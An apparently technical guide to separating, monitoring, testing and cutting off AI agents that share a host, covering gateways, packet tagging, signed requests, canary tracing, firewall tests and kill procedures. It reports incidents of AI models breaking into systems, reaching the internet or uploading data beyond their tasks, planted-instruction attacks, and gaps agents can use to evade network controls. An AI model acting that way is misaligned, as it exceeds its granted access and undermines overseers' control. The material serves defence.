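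Many gateways and services identify the agent in a header, such as `X-Agent-ID: agent-b`. Agent C can write the same line, and if the gateway forwards it, the service attributes C's request to B. The service can trust the header only if the gateway deletes any such header that arrives from an agent and writes a new one after authenticating the sender. The service must also accept the header only over a connection on which the gateway has proved its own identity. Between companies, a signed statement is safer. The signature should cover the agent's identity, the intended recipient, the request and an expiry time, so that another program can't reuse the statement for something else.

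The IETF draft by Shang and colleagues notes that existing credentials don't reliably show which agent sent traffic through a shared gateway. To make up for this, a gateway has to keep several things for each agent:

| What the gateway keeps for each agent | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The authenticated instance behind each incoming connection or stream | C's requests count as B's |
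| The destinations and operations it may use | Every agent gets what any of them needs |
| Its own key for each outside service | Revoking one key stops every agent |
| The outgoing connection, stream and time of each request | Nobody can trace a complaint to an agent |
| Its own cookies, stored replies and database sessions | C receives a page that the gateway fetched with B's login |
| Its own limits on speed and spending | C uses up the quota that B needs |
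| The time when its access ends | Open streams continue after the company revokes it |

Databases often authenticate a connection only when it opens, so a gateway in front of the payroll database needs a separate pool of connections for each agent that may use it.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, makes several of these points in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions", and if it uses a single credential, all agents look identical in the logs. He also warns against forwarding the caller's token, because every program along the path could steal it. The proxy can instead obtain a new short-lived credential for each call. When an agent works for a person, he recommends that each request carry both identities and be limited to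 what both are allowed to do.

### ProcRoute's split mode: a number on every packet

*ProcRoute* can carry an agent's identity off the host by writing it into packets. In its split mode, the host connects to a gateway through a WireGuard tunnel. The kernel program on the host looks up the principal of the calling process and marks the socket with that principal's number, but doesn't refuse any connections. A second program copies the number into the header of each packet that enters the tunnel. Traffic from a process without a principal carries the number 0.

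Suppose A, B and C have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the host's address inside the tunnel is 10.8.0.5. The gateway handles each packet in this order:

1. It reads the principal's number, the policy number and the sender's tunnel address.
2. It drops the packet if the principal's number is 0.
3. It looks for a grant to this sender and this number that covers the destination, and drops the packet if there is none.
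4. It checks the port and protocol.
5. It clears the numbers from the header and forwards the packet.

A packet from 10.8.0.5 with the number 2 can reach the payroll database, but one with the number 3 can't. The gateway looks up the sender's address and the number together, so number 2 may stand for a different agent with different rights on another machine. To save time, the gateway caches an approved connection for five seconds.

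Split mode also cuts off open connections faster than local mode. When the policy changes, the gateway drops packets that carry an old policy number. The change took a median of 190 microseconds, long enough to copy roughly 0.2 MB at the throughput Sagayam measured. Local mode can leave an old TCP connection open for up to a second.

WireGuard authenticates the whole packet, so nobody along the path can change the number. It also ties each machine's key to its tunnel address, so another machine can't pose as the host. The design assumes that the agents lack CAP_NET_ADMIN, the administrative right needed to mark a socket, and that the attacker doesn't control the host's kernel, since root could write any number. If an attacker did take over the host, the gateway would still limit it to the combined rights of A, B and C, about what a good address rule would do.

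Standard headers have no field for a principal, so ProcRoute reuses existing ones. In IPv4, the principal's number replaces the identification field, which receivers need to reassemble packets that a router has split, so ProcRoute forbids splitting. The policy number replaces the byte that carries traffic priority and congestion signals. The gateway then resets that byte to zero, which loses any earlier priority setting. One byte holds only 256 values, so a company that changes its policy often would have to handle repeated numbers. In IPv6, the principal's number goes into the 20-bit flow label, which has room for about a million principals but which some routers use to spread traffic over several paths. For networks that need these fields, Sagayam suggests a dedicated extra header inside the tunnel, which would make packets slightly larger.

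Unless local enforcement is also on, a refused program gets no error and waits until its connection times out. The gateway exempts some traffic from its checks, including DNS queries to its own resolver, so the DNS gap in the account rules remains. The number belongs to the process that opened the connection. If C uses the shared tool server, its requests arrive with the tool server's number, so the gateway can't trace them to C.

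### Grimlock: tying the agent to the encrypted channel

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grimlock*, propose a different design for agents that call one another across machines and clouds. The team works at the games company Roblox. Each agent runs alone in a confidential virtual machine, so a hardware report on that machine describes one agent's environment. Another confidential virtual machine on each host runs the guard, a proxy that receives all of the agents' traffic because eBPF programs redirect it there. The agent's code doesn't have to change, and a call works like this:

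1. The agent calls connect(). The guard records which virtual machine the connection came from, the addresses and destination port, a hash of the requested rights and an expiry time.
2. The guard opens an ordinary TLS connection to the guard on the destination's host.
3. The guards derive a value from the connection's secret keys: cb = Exporter(TLS, label, ctx). The context, ctx, contains a fresh random number, the intended recipient and the requested rights.
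4. The responding side returns hardware evidence that includes a hash of cb.
5. A verifier checks the evidence against the operator's policy and issues a scope token, a short-lived permission that lists the rights and works only on this connection.
6. The receiving guard checks the token's rights, recipient, expiry time and connection. Only then does it pass the decrypted data to the destination agent.

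The value cb is meant to stop an attacker from passing on a genuine hardware report from another machine. It depends on the secrets of one TLS connection, so a report made for that connection doesn't fit any other. A copied scope token fails for the same reason. Attestation happens after TLS has set up the connection, so standard TLS software needs no changes.

*Grimlock* is a short workshop paper that reports no measurements, such as the delay per connection or the memory needed to run one virtual machine per agent, and no tests of whether an agent can get around the guard. The design also needs a guard at both ends of a connection. It could protect calls between the company's own agents, but the bank and public websites would have to run the guard too before they could learn anything from it. A misled agent would still get a valid token for anything the policy allows.

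### What an outside service can find out

Suppose C floods a website with requests. The website's operator knows the address 192.0.2.10, the time and the content of the requests. Blocking the address also blocks A and B. If the company rents the address from a cloud provider, the operator can trace it only to that provider.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that it is hard to link an agent to the account behind it because the evidence is split between two parties. The affected service has the harmful requests, which don't identify the model provider or the account. The provider has logs that connect every model call to an account, but no efficient way to find the right session among so many.

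Their solution is to place a marker, called a canary, where the agent will read it. If an unknown agent keeps writing to a shop's support address, an authorised body such as a platform's abuse team could put a unique code like RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply. The agent's harness sends the reply to the model, so the code appears in the provider's log. The provider searches a narrow time window of the log for the code and finds the session and the account. An operator who wants to hide could rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, so the protocol also uses a second kind of marker, made from features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. In the team's tests, exact codes worked almost perfectly when the operator didn't try to hide, and the second kind of marker survived rewriting.

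The method requires a provider that hosts the model, keeps logs and cooperates, so it can't trace an agent that runs on a model its owner hosts. Someone also has to get text to the agent at a known time. The search ends at an account, and if A, B and C share one API key, the company still has to work out which of them was responsible, which would be quicker if each had its own key.

One of the paper's examples is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own tests, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Both companies' accounts support this. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, based on an analysis of more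 than 17,000 recorded events, but the company didn't yet know which model the system used. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the companies linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to the agents. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to an account on a third company's service where the agents had stored files. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

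The evidence contained a clue to the source, but it took a week after the intrusion to connect the two companies. Source addresses alone would have been unreliable for tracing the intrusion, because the agents relayed some of their requests through other companies' services, including a rented container.

### Signed requests

An agent can sign its requests so that websites can recognise it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies a method known as Web Bot Auth. The agent's owner publishes its public keys at an HTTPS address, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key and names that address in a header. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature. It can then log, limit or block requests by key address, as it does by IP address today. The signature is part of the request, so it can pass through a proxy and doesn't depend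 on the source address.

The draft forbids websites to base any policy on the header until they have fetched the keys and found one that fits the signature, because until then the header is only a claim. A valid signature proves that someone with a published key signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it may do what it asks. The draft recommends separate keys and separate key addresses for agents that their owner wants to distinguish. If the company signed everything at its gateway with one key, websites again couldn't tell A, B and C apart.

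The minimum signature covers the website's name but not the page or the action. Anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can prevent most of this reuse by also signing the method, the path and a digest of the content. The draft defines no way to revoke a key. If the company removes a stolen key from its list, each website continues to accept the key until that website reloads the list, which may take a day with the settings in the draft's example. Checking signatures can also make a website a confused deputy, because the website fetches an address that a stranger chose. The draft advises websites to refuse addresses inside private networks.

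The IETF working group for Web Bot Auth adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. The draft is unfinished, and this version expires on 5 March 2027. Some large companies already support the method. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes how the company, which delivers and protects websites, verifies signatures for its customers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some requests from some of its agents. A missing signature therefore doesn't rule out a Google agent. Google advises websites to keep using IP addresses, reverse DNS (looking up the name that belongs to an address) and the name a program gives for itself.

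Even a perfect signature may identify only the agent, which could be working for thousands of people. If one of them uses it to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only block the agent for everyone. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes a November 2026 proposal that would let users identify themselves to different degrees and would attach reputation and accountability to them. The two companies were still inviting feedback and forming a working group.

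### The case against permanent identifiers

A permanent identifier lets websites compile a record of what an agent does. Suppose C researches a company that its employer may want to buy, and signs as the same agent everywhere. Two websites that compare their logs can link its visits, and someone might guess the plan. A personal assistant's record could include details of its user's health and finances.

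Meunier and Major designed their protocol for agents that want a public identity. They warn against keys that belong to one person and against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless these are strictly necessary. Changing the key gives little privacy because the agent's identifier is the address where its keys are, and that address stays the same so that websites can recognise the agent after a key change.

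Short-lived identifiers limit this tracking, and the company doesn't need a list that matches them to agents if it computes a different one for each website and month:

identifier = HMAC(secret, agent + website + month)

HMAC combines a secret key with some text to produce a digest that only someone with the key can reproduce. A bookshop could then recognise C throughout November and limit C without affecting A, but it couldn't match C's identifier with the one C uses at a newspaper. If the bookshop complained, the company could recompute its agents' November identifiers and find C. The company would have to keep the key for as long as complaints might arrive.

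Even with these identifiers, both websites receive traffic from 192.0.2.10, so they can link the visits to the company, if not to C. The identifiers therefore give useful protection to a company with hundreds of agents but almost none to a household with one. Short-lived identifiers also let a badly behaved agent start each month with a clean record, so a website has reason to trust a new identifier less.

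The canary method avoids continuous identification because the provider searches its logs only after someone reports harm. But it works only if the provider stores customers' prompts together with their accounts, which is a privacy risk.

The company can choose a different balance for each destination. The bank needs a stable identity for the copy of B that makes payments, and the bank already knows who its customer is. A public website that C visits once needs at most an identifier valid for that site.

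## Testing the separation and cutting off one agent

Reading the configuration isn't enough to check that these controls work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. Trying to open an outside connection from inside that environment would probably have revealed the mistake.

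### Sixteen connection attempts

On the example host, agents A, B and C each try to reach all four destinations. A process that the company never registered, running under user ID 2004, does the same.

| | Code server | Payroll database | Public web | Model API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (2001) | open | refuse | refuse | open |
| Agent B (2002) | refuse | open | refuse | open |
| Agent C (2003) | refuse | refuse | open | open |
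| Unregistered process (2004) | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Six attempts must succeed and ten must fail. An attempt succeeds if a network connection opens. If the payroll database accepts C's connection and then rejects its certificate, the network rule has failed, even though C can't read the salaries. An attempt can also fail because the destination is down, which isn't evidence that the rule works. Every column has at least one attempt that must succeed, so an outage shows up in the results.

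For the account rules, an administrator can run the test as root with a short script. Here 203.0.113.90 stands for a test website that the company runs outside its own network:

```
for uid in 2001 2002 2003 2004; do
  for dest in "198.51.100.30 443" "198.51.100.20 5432" \
              "203.0.113.90 443" "203.0.113.5 443"; do
    setpriv --reuid=$uid --clear-groups nc -z -w 3 $dest \
      && echo "$uid $dest open" || echo "$uid $dest closed"
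  done
done
```

If the rules match control groups or sandboxes, the script has to start each attempt through the launcher that starts the agents. Otherwise the attempts come from the administrator's own group and test the wrong rules.

The first set of account rules shown earlier gives the correct result in only 12 of the 16 attempts. Those rules restrict accounts 2001 to 2003 and accept everything else. The company's firewall lets the whole host reach all four destinations, so the unregistered process can open all four connections. The administrator can fix this by changing the last line to `meta skuid 1000-60000 reject`, which covers ordinary accounts on most Linux systems. Any other account in that range then needs its own lines, including one for DNS.

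The number of connection attempts in the test grows with the number of agents. The earlier example of ten agents and 32 destinations needs 11 × 32 = 352 attempts, of which 50 must succeed. A script can still run all 352 after every change to the rules, the kernel or the container software.

Watching the agents at work is a poor substitute for these attempts. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* reports that Cohere, an AI company, caught an Alibaba model trying to upload a test string to an outside server during an unrelated task. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, so a trial of 1,000 calls would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing it. The harness can also send data without the model's involvement. Roy and Narang's *AI Agent Governance* describes a researcher's test in which the coding agent Grok Build uploaded whole repositories in the background, including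 files the model had been told not to read. The company should therefore also run each real harness behind the rules for a while and read the list of refused connections.

### Child processes, restarts, names, IPv6 and a missing policy service

The 16 attempts cover only the simplest route out, so each agent needs further tests.

The tester should start with child processes, because they make most of an agent's connections. Each agent should start a shell that runs a script, and the script should try to reach a forbidden destination. The agent should also ask other services, such as Docker or the system's job scheduler, to start a program for it. Seznam, a Czech internet company, warns in the documentation for its agent sandbox that the sandbox's network rules don't apply to containers the agent starts. The tester should also check that the agent can't become root, because root could delete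 the rules. For this reason, ccvm, a tool that runs coding agents in virtual machines, takes away the agent's administrator commands whenever someone sets a list of permitted destinations.

After a restart, an agent should get the same results as before. This catches rules that refer to a control group's old number.

To test DNS, agent B can look up a made-up name under a domain the company owns. If the query reaches that domain's name server, the DNS gap is still open. Where a proxy or firewall filters connections by name, the tester should also try to connect to the company's outside test server while claiming the name of a permitted site, and the connection must fail. ccvm avoids lookups during the agent's work by resolving the permitted names at launch and giving the agent a fixed list of addresses. This presumably causes trouble if a service moves to a new address during a long run.

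Every attempt that must fail should also be tested over IPv6. The host and the test destination both need working IPv6, or the attempts will fail whether or not the rules block them. The account rules should pass these tests because their accept lines cover only IPv4 and their final line rejects both versions.

Finally, the tester stops the program that makes the policy decisions. In the set-up from the previous sections, that program is the proxy, and stopping it should leave only one of the 16 connections working, from B to the payroll database, because the kernel enforces that rule itself. A separate test is to overload the program. Guidi (2026), in *Moon MCHN*, reports a bug in his own tool for running virtual machines, which looked up the name that a machine claimed before deciding on its connection. All machines shared a limited number of lookups, so malicious code in one machine could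 use them up and cause the others' connections to be refused. The tester can imitate this by overloading the proxy from C's account while A and B try their permitted destinations. Gopalakrishna's 36 checks for connection escrow are a good source of further cases.

### Settings that fail silently

Running agents as systemd services with `IPAddressDeny=any`, as suggested earlier, blocks their traffic only if the system-wide copy of systemd starts them. Users can also start services through their own copy, with the option `--user`, where the same line looks correct but blocks nothing. InsiderLLM found that such services let all traffic through. A user had already shown this in *Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --user scopes*, a 2022 thread on systemd's mailing list. A shell started system-wide with this setting lost every test packet, but when it was started with `--user`, the packets got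 out.

Poettering (2022), systemd's lead developer, explained in the same thread that the filter uses eBPF, which the kernel reserves for privileged processes. He added that most of systemd's sandbox settings "degrade gracefully" because the project values portable service files more than the sandbox. The manual for systemd confirms that the address settings "will have no effect" on systems without eBPF support for control groups, and recommends against relying on them alone. Related settings behave differently when they can't work:

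| systemd setting | Purpose | What happens if it can't work |
|---|---|---|
| `IPAddressDeny=` | Block addresses | The service starts without the block |
| `BPFProgram=` | Attach a custom program, such as a connect() check | If the program is missing, the service starts and systemd logs a warning |
| `NFTSet=` | Give the firewall the service's current control-group number | systemd ignores the failure |
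| `IPEgressFilterPath=` | Attach a custom packet filter | The service fails |

Only the last one is safe by itself. `NFTSet=` is still useful because it passes on the new control-group number after each restart. With any of the first three, the launcher can try a forbidden connection from inside the new group before starting the agent, and stop if the connection opens.

InsiderLLM's other example is a firewall rule that harms the wrong users. Suppose an administrator wants to block only agent C and writes "accept every account except 2003, then reject the rest":

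```
meta skuid != 2003 accept
reject
```

The rule blocks C, but it also rejects the last packets of every other user's connections. After a program closes a connection, the kernel may still have a few packets to send, and these no longer belong to an open socket. In the kernel code that the e Foundation republishes for its version of Android, the account test gives no result for a packet without a socket, so the first line doesn't match and the packet reaches the reject line. Other users may notice only that some connections close slowly or with errors. Naming the accounts to reject, as in `meta skuid 2003 reject`, avoids the problem.

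### What a log entry needs

Each of the ten refusals should leave a log entry that names the right agent. An entry for a connection by B's payslip copy could look like this:

```
time=2026-12-05T09:14:03.221Z host=192.0.2.10 instance=b-payslips-7f3
owner=payroll task=payslips-2026-11 uid=2002 cgroup=/agents/b-payslips
pid=48112 parent=48090 exe=/usr/bin/psql cert=spiffe://company/agent-b
src_port=51514 dest=198.51.100.20:5432 decision=allow rule=payroll-1 policy=212
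```

The most important field is the instance, a name that the launcher creates for one run and never reuses. It is needed because Linux reuses process IDs, both copies of B share user ID 2002, and the next run may use the same control-group path. The source port lets an investigator match the entry with a gateway's translation table. The rule and policy numbers show why the connection was open at that moment, even if the policy has since changed.

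According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* (2026), OpenShell logs the destination, the executable and the reason for every decision. These fields don't identify the agent when A and C run the same download tool, so the company also needs to record the sandbox. Biometric Update describes an IBM design in which, when an agent works for a person, the audit records name the person as the subject and the agent as the actor.

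The log should include permitted connections too, because a misled agent does its damage through them. It should also be sent off the host quickly, since an attacker with root access could edit it there.

Without such a log, finding out afterwards can take a great deal of work. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search its records for the incidents, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and looked for signs such as public IP addresses. A complete log of outgoing connections would probably have narrowed that search considerably.

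### When every connection follows the rules

An agent can pass all these tests and still do harm. Suppose a malicious document misleads B into writing salary records to a folder it shares with C, and C uploads them to a website. B may read salaries and C may use the web, so the network rules allow every connection involved.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on research computing clusters, where many users' jobs share machines and storage. Its system, AEGIS, gives each agent a signed profile of the files, network destinations, tools, running time and sharing with other agents that its task requires. AEGIS ties the profile to the agent's job number in Slurm, the program that schedules jobs on many clusters.

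On each machine, an eBPF program records when the agent opens files, reads, writes, connects, sends data or starts programs. Once a second, a collector signs these records and sends them to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. Depending on the severity of a deviation, AEGIS can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to shared files, suspend the job, or kill the job and revoke its credentials.

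The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes to a file path and another reads from it within a set time, unless the profiles allow them to share.

The team staged four attacks on one machine, three times each. Three planted instructions, one each in a data file, a temporary folder shared with another job, and a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected all of them, after a median of about half a second. That delay mostly reflects the set-up, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With reports every 100 milliseconds, detection took 50 milliseconds. With one-second reports, the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. Recording slowed file reads by up to 28% in a worst-case test, and it slowed connections by 4%.

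AEGIS detects a violation after it happens. In the team's controlled runs, the attacks sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, which was the entire payload for the three that planted instructions. A short list of salaries would also have gotten out before detection. Suspending or killing the job takes more time.

The controlled runs compared AEGIS with simpler defences on recorded attacks. Scanning outgoing data, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks. A system that looked for unusual behaviour in each agent separately caught none. When the team switched off the comparison between agents, AEGIS missed the coordinated attack, which the paper calls "only visible when the verifier correlates behavior across agents".

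This is true when each agent stays within its own profile, as B and C do in the example. On the real machine, though, the coordinated attack also touched forbidden files, which AEGIS flagged without comparing agents. One careless step by an attacker may therefore expose a joint attack, but the company can't rely on attackers being careless.

AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, including one in which two agents were allowed to cooperate. With so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%, which would be too high for agents that perform thousands of actions a day. The profiles can also be too permissive. If the company lets B and C share a folder without limits, passing salaries through it isn't a violation. On the example host, removing that shared folder takes less work than monitoring it.

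### Cutting off agent C

Suppose the company's logs show that C is misbehaving. A block takes seconds to apply and to undo, so the administrator can start before anyone is certain. The order of the steps matters:

1. Refuse new connections. The administrator adds a line at the top of the host's rules with `nft insert rule inet agents output meta skuid 2003 reject`. Because it comes before the DNS line, it also stops C's name lookups. The shared tool server must refuse C as well, or C can still connect through it.

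2. Close open connections. The new line applies to every packet, so C's own connections stop at once, unless an earlier line accepts all established connections. With ProcRoute, an old TCP connection can last up to a second longer. The proxy and the tool server have their own connections to outside services on C's behalf, and the administrator has to close these separately.

3. Revoke credentials. The company cancels C's model API key, its tokens and any login sessions at outside services. It should do the same for every other key that C could read. Certificates and bearer tokens may work until they expire, so the services that accept them should refuse C by name in the meantime. If C has already sent a key to an outsider, this step can't wait for the first two, because a block on the host doesn't affect someone using the key elsewhere.

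4. Stop the processes. Linux can freeze a whole control group and later kill it with one command each, so C's processes can't start new ones while the administrator works through a list. The network block comes first because the kernel keeps sending data that a process handed over before it froze. The administrator should also look for C's programs outside the group, such as containers and scheduled jobs.

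5. Prevent a restart from inheriting access. Service managers often restart a program that dies, so the administrator has to disable C's service and remove its entry from the launcher. The line from the first step disappears when the host reboots or reloads its rules, so it also belongs in the rules file. If C later returns to work, it should start as a new instance with new credentials.

6. Keep the evidence. This has to begin while C's processes are frozen, because killing them destroys their memory. The company should copy the memory, files, conversation history and logs to another machine, and ask the model provider to keep its records. Some tools make this difficult. Guidi warns that force-stopping Moon MCHN's background service stops every virtual machine, and that a stopped machine loses its disk.

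The administrator then repeats the 16 attempts. Now only four should succeed, two each for A and B, and all of C's should fail. This is worth rehearsing on an ordinary day, timed from the decision to cut C off to C's last packet, to measure how quickly the company can revoke access.

### When to block the whole host

Blocking 192.0.2.10 at the company's firewall takes one change and doesn't require knowing which process is responsible. It also blocks A and B, so the steps above are better when an agent has been misled but the host is healthy.

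Cutting off one agent isn't enough if the kernel may be compromised, because every per-agent control on the host relies on it. An attacker can compromise the kernel through the firewall itself. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* reports on a flaw in the kernel code behind nftables, caused by one misplaced exclamation mark, that let an ordinary local user become root and escape from a container. The kernel's developers fixed it on 5 February 2026, and a security company published a full description in June. If C had run commands on an unpatched host, the company couldn't trust the user IDs, the control groups or the rules. It would have to block the host from outside and replace the credentials of all three agents.

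The same applies if an attacker may control the identity service. Someone who can register identities in SPIRE can obtain a certificate for agent-b and use it to pass as B to the payroll database. The company then has to stop every service on every host from accepting SPIRE's certificates until it has replaced the signing keys.

A broad stop also makes sense when nobody knows how far a problem extends. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its security tests, found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. The incidents dated back to April and involved three models, so pausing only one would have left the others running.

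A blocked host should stay switched on so that investigators can still copy its memory. Meanwhile, A and B can move to a clean machine with new credentials, which is much faster if the company has already prepared the machine.

### Enforcement from separate hardware

NVIDIA's Sentry runs on a separate network card and is meant to work even when the host can't be trusted. NVIDIA (2026) describes two main parts. A proxy decrypts the agent's traffic and checks requests against company policy. A second component reads the host's memory from the card to check what the agent's container or virtual machine is running, without relying on the host's software. Sentry can then block or quarantine the agent, and it keeps its records on the card, where the agent can't alter them.

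In NVIDIA's design, the card sits on the machine's only path to the model. Cutting that path quickly stops an agent from deciding on new actions. It doesn't stop a script the agent has already started, so the quarantine also has to cover the agent's other traffic and its processes.

Reading memory from outside makes it harder for C to pose as B, but it may not be enough against an attacker who controls the kernel, because that attacker can change the kernel's list of processes, which is in the same memory. Sentry would then be more reliable for isolating the whole machine than for choosing between A, B and C.

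Published evidence is limited. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that NVIDIA gave few details about its claim of containment within milliseconds, and that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers for now. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry as part of a reference design that needs supported hardware. A company with one ordinary Linux host can already isolate that host from outside with its existing firewall.
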